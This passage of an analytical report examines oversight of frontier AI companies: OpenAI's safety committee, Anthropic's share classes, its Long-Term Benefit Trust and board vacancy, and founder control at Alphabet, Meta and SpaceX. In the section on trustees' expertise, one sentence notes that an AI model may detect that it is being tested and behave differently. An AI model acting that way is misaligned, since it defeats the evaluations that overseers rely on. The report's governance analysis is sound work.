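Outside assessors could give the committee another source of information. In November, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce began examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside OpenAI, under the plan in the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would help the committee most if they could report to it directly.

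The committee would still need its own staff to follow up on what it hears. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind Not For Private Gain, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, the campaign found no public sign that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

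That remark answered a question about safety research, which the foundation was never meant to do. The committee's lack of known staff is more worrying, though company employees may be helping it without a public announcement. Outsiders also cannot see its minutes, the contract behind its approval right or the 2024 resolution that defines its authority. Some secrecy is reasonable, but publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, delayed and approved with conditions would give attackers little help.

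OpenAI's critics have asked for such details in the annual public report required by the company's agreement with California. The agreement also gives the foundation free use of the company's employees and resources where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, so the board could insist that the committee have its own staff.

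## Who appoints and removes directors: Anthropic and founder-controlled companies

Directors can defy management only as long as the people who elect them allow it. Suppose a company starts with an independent board, a fifth of the directors leave each year, and the chief executive chooses every replacement. After n years, 0.8ⁿ of the original directors remain, which is about half after three years and a third after five. A chief executive who also controls most of the shareholders' votes can usually remove directors without waiting for them to leave.

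An elector who cares about safety can use the same power to keep directors who refuse to approve a release and replace those who have stopped asking questions. OpenAI gives this power to a foundation that shares most of its directors with the company. Anthropic splits it between a trust and the founders. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold it.

### How Anthropic divides the votes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each closed on November 20, according to Anthropic (2026), but the buyers got very little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its share prospectus, describes five classes of stock:

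| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
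| N | Mostly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers most shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4% (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), but their shares are Class N, so neither company can vote for any director.

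A majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders decides how the Class F share votes (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026), so four people can control 50.1% of the general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names the seven, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, so the managers who make the company's main safety claims also hold two of the four votes needed to direct the Class F share.

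If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and it disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought up the Class A shares could still win only three seats, because the trust would still elect the rest.

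The founders also have a lot of money at stake, unlike the trustees, who own no stock. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on November 20. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost each founder about $1.1 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and the loss on the part they keep would be about $210 million each.

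The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive but could not take him off the board, because his seat depends on the general vote, which the founders control. The founders could remove him from their own company for "cause". If they didn't, the directors who had dismissed him might have to keep sharing their papers and meetings with him.

### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

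Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, and according to Zinner they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has to please other trustees, not managers or investors. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so a vote on a new trustee could fail in a two-to-two tie.

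Managers still have some influence. The trustees must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. The trust is supposed to keep the board independent, but KSL explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from this requirement.

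Advance notice lets an executive object before the trustees vote, but not veto their decision. When the trust added the security expert Richard Fontaine as a trustee, Anthropic said that trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission or made the trustees less independent.

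### The empty seat

The trust's majority on the board did not last long. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026. In April it filled the fourth seat by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, left in May.

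His seat was still empty in early October, and there was no public sign by early December that the trust had filled it. One of the three other seats was also getting a new director. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi before the listing, but an early version of the prospectus said the general vote would elect the Amodeis and a third director whom Anthropic had yet to name.

With only seven seats, one vacancy can reverse a decision. The chief executive could break ties under the charter in force before the listing, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, as loops notes. If the new charter keeps that rule, a disagreement between the trust's directors and the others would end as follows:

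| Seats filled | Trust's directors | Other directors | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| All but one of the trust's | 3 | 3 | The other directors, because the chief executive breaks the tie |
| All but one of the trust's and the third general seat | 3 | 2 | The trust's directors |

Real boards rarely split so neatly. Suppose that management proposes an unsafe release and the Amodeis vote for it. Each of the trust's four directors has a 0.8 probability of voting to stop it, and the third general director has a 0.4 probability, all independently. Stopping it takes four votes, so the probability that a full board does so is 0.8⁴ + (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 × 0.4), or 0.57. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, its three remaining directors and the third general director must all vote to stop the release, and the probability falls to 0.8³ × 0.4, or 0.20.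 These probabilities are invented, but the size of the drop shows why filling the seat is urgent.

The founders might be more cautious than the trust's directors, and the tie-break could then stop a release. Anthropic has limited access to a model before, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. But the trust exists to check the founders when they are wrong, and the vacancy makes that harder.

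According to a chart that Zinner drew from the final prospectus, one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the founders or the rest of the board must give that approval, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats. It would then have a dependable majority only when it and the approving party agreed on the fourth director.

### Who can overrule the trust

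When Anthropic first announced the trust, it said it expected most changes to require the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But "failsafe" provisions would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that such a structure is rarely right on the first try. It therefore wanted a way to correct mistakes, but one that would become harder to use as the stakes grew.

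This worried outsiders because Anthropic did not publish the details. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but had the same objection, that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In October, less than a month before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

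The charter itself gave the trust some protection. loops found that the charter let stockholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. Any power to act without the trust's consent therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was private.

The listing made the founders a more likely threat to the trust than outside investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very difficult to change and that doing so would require substantial agreement among several parties. Both can be right, because the founders and employees are separate parties that may often want the same thing.

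The trust's safety depends on how large a majority is needed to change it and on who votes. A supermajority requirement offers less protection when one holder starts with 50.1% of the vote. For illustration, if a change required two-thirds of the general vote, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or a third of the Class A votes. Judging by the published shareholdings, their own Class A stock probably gives them about 7% of the general vote on top of the 50.1%, so they would need only about 22% of the remaining Class A votes. As the founders give their shares away, they would need more votes from others, unless the recipients voted with them.

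A separate employee vote would be a stronger check if employees were likely to side with the trust. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests they are not, since about nine in ten employees there signed a letter backing the chief executive. If Anthropic's trust forced out a founder or held back a profitable model for months, founders and staff could unite against it in the same way, but they would have a formal vote instead of a petition.

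The trust could protect itself partly by explaining its decisions well, which OpenAI's old board failed to do. It could also publish a plain-language version of the full rules for overruling it, including who votes, how the votes count and how much notice the trustees get. Employees would then know before any crisis what a vote against the trust would mean.

### What the trustees and directors know

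Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The current trustees cover the last three much better than the first:

| Person | Role | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | Global health and evaluating charities |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | National security policy |
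| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economics and central banking |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Physics and large scientific projects |
| Dario Amodei | Director and chief executive | AI research |
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board and president | Managing Anthropic |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | Running Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director | Government and corporate finance |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | Medicine and running a drug company |

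Only Dario Amodei is clearly able to judge a technical safety claim about a frontier model without help, and he is one of the people who make those claims. Stubbs could probably judge the statistics, such as how much one can infer about rare failures from a run of clean tests. Narasimhan knows enough biology to question a claim about biological weapons, and drug companies have long experience of proving to skeptical regulators that a product is safe. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently. None of the outsiders is known for evaluating AI models or for cybersecurity.

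The trust used to have more of this knowledge. Its first members included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that works on security. Shah is the only one of the original five still on the trust. No current trustee has anything like Christiano's ability to see what testers left out of an evaluation.

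Anthropic's board has also set up a safety and risk committee, which it lacked when Stelling and colleagues graded the industry's safety frameworks in 2025. In late October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are independent of management and have held demanding jobs, but neither has a background in AI. With only two members, the committee also can't settle a disagreement by a vote. OpenAI's equivalent has two AI researchers among its five members. Adding someone who has tested models for dangerous capabilities would improve Anthropic's committee more than adding another executive, and the trust's empty seat is an obvious opportunity to do so.

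### A body for governance or for safety

Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the list of trustees supports this view. They are accomplished people who would be a strong choice for overseeing a large foundation or a bank. They have reputations to protect and no financial stake in the company, which should help them resist pressure.

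Anthropic can reply that the trust was meant to make most of the directors answer to someone without a financial interest, not to judge models. In explaining the design, it argued that ordinary corporate law makes directors answer to stockholders, while much of the harm from AI could fall on people who have no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the damage. Without such a trust, directors of a public benefit corporation may take those people into account, but nobody can remove them for failing to.

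On this account, the trust's main job is to choose good directors and watch how they balance profit against public safety. Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic's example of a suitable task was making sure leaders have reasons to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing the race to market.

Trustees also have to think about more than dangerous models. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) stressed his understanding of how economies react to sudden change, which is relevant if AI replaces a lot of jobs. According to Daniela Amodei, quoted by Kahn, Anthropic chose Stubbs partly for his record of following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing opinion in his field. A trust made up entirely of AI safety researchers might share blind spots, and many of them would have ties to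 Anthropic or its rivals.

This would be a good answer if the trustees had used their general judgment to find directors with specialist knowledge, but so far they haven't. The four people known to have held the trust's seats, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, all built their careers in business or government. One possible reason is that people without technical training can struggle to tell an expert on AI safety from someone who merely talks about it well, just as a generalist board can struggle to recognize good advice. Another is that the trustees may have looked for specialists and found that the best ones worked for a competitor or didn't want the job.

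Anthropic's structure separates expertise from independence. The founders understand the models and hold a majority of the general vote, while the trust's directors are independent but depend on others to explain the evidence. This could work if the trust's directors had their own technical staff or routinely heard from outside evaluators. METR's work inside the company in autumn 2026 shows that evaluators can learn a great deal there, but the directors need someone to tell them which findings matter.

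### Whether Anthropic's board must approve a release

Most of Anthropic's releases don't need the board's approval, because the company's safety policy usually requires managers only to inform the board and the trust. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The board has final authority over the company, so it could still order managers not to release a model, but it would have to act before the launch.

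The trust has even less direct control. Popular AI notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, but the powers Anthropic has described are mostly rights to information. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares under the pre-listing charter. If the trustees object, they can try to persuade their directors to stop the action, or replace those directors.

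Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. Suppose the trustees learn about a dangerous release ten days in advance and find that two of their four directors support it. They would have to remove both, find two replacements who understood the evidence, and get the new board to meet and vote. They could prepare by keeping a short list of people willing to join at once, ideally including at least one who can judge model evaluations.

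The exception is a case based largely on the danger that rivals' models already pose. Either the board or the trust can refuse to approve such a case. This power could become more important over time, because a company is most likely to use that argument when it can't show that its own model is safe. The trustees are also best prepared to assess this argument, because judging whether a rival would really go ahead, or whether a pause would reduce the danger, takes knowledge of politics, economics and national security as well as AI.

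The trust's most useful power over safety may be its right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, because it lets trustees without technical training consult experts. Requesting a review every year would give them a second opinion even when they had no reason for suspicion.

Little is known about how the trust has used its powers. It has appointed directors and trustees, and it contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or refused an approval. It may have changed decisions in private, or management may have avoided proposals it expected the trust to oppose. The trust could publish a count of the reviews it has requested and the approvals it has given or refused.

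### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founders have even more control at three of Anthropic's main rivals. In 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths at Meta. Both companies give their founders' shares ten votes each. The recent listing of SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, concentrated power in its chief executive, Elon Musk, as Ya Libnan notes. None of the three has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so the founders can decide who fills every board seat.

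Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives. If either man's outside directors refused to approve a release he wanted, he could replace them, even if they met the stock exchanges' independence tests.

Alphabet is somewhat different because neither Page nor Brin is its chief executive. In a dispute between the board and Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, they could back either side. An outside director's hold on a board seat therefore depends on two people who know the technology well but have enormous fortunes in the company's stock.

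Alphabet's board had more scientific knowledge in 2025 than Anthropic's outside directors have now. Its chair, John Hennessy, is a distinguished computer scientist, and another director, Frances Arnold, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for her work on engineering proteins. Meta's outside directors were mainly executives and investors. Neither Alphabet nor Meta had a board committee devoted to AI safety. Both companies and SpaceX have since signed the White House commitments, which call for such a committee to be independent, but a founder who controls the votes can still replace the committee's members.

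Founder control can protect a cautious company from impatient investors, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for adopting it, but it also protects a founder who ignores warnings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to Ya Libnan, shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had pushed back. With about three-fifths of the votes, Zuckerberg could defeat their proposals even if every other shareholder supported them.
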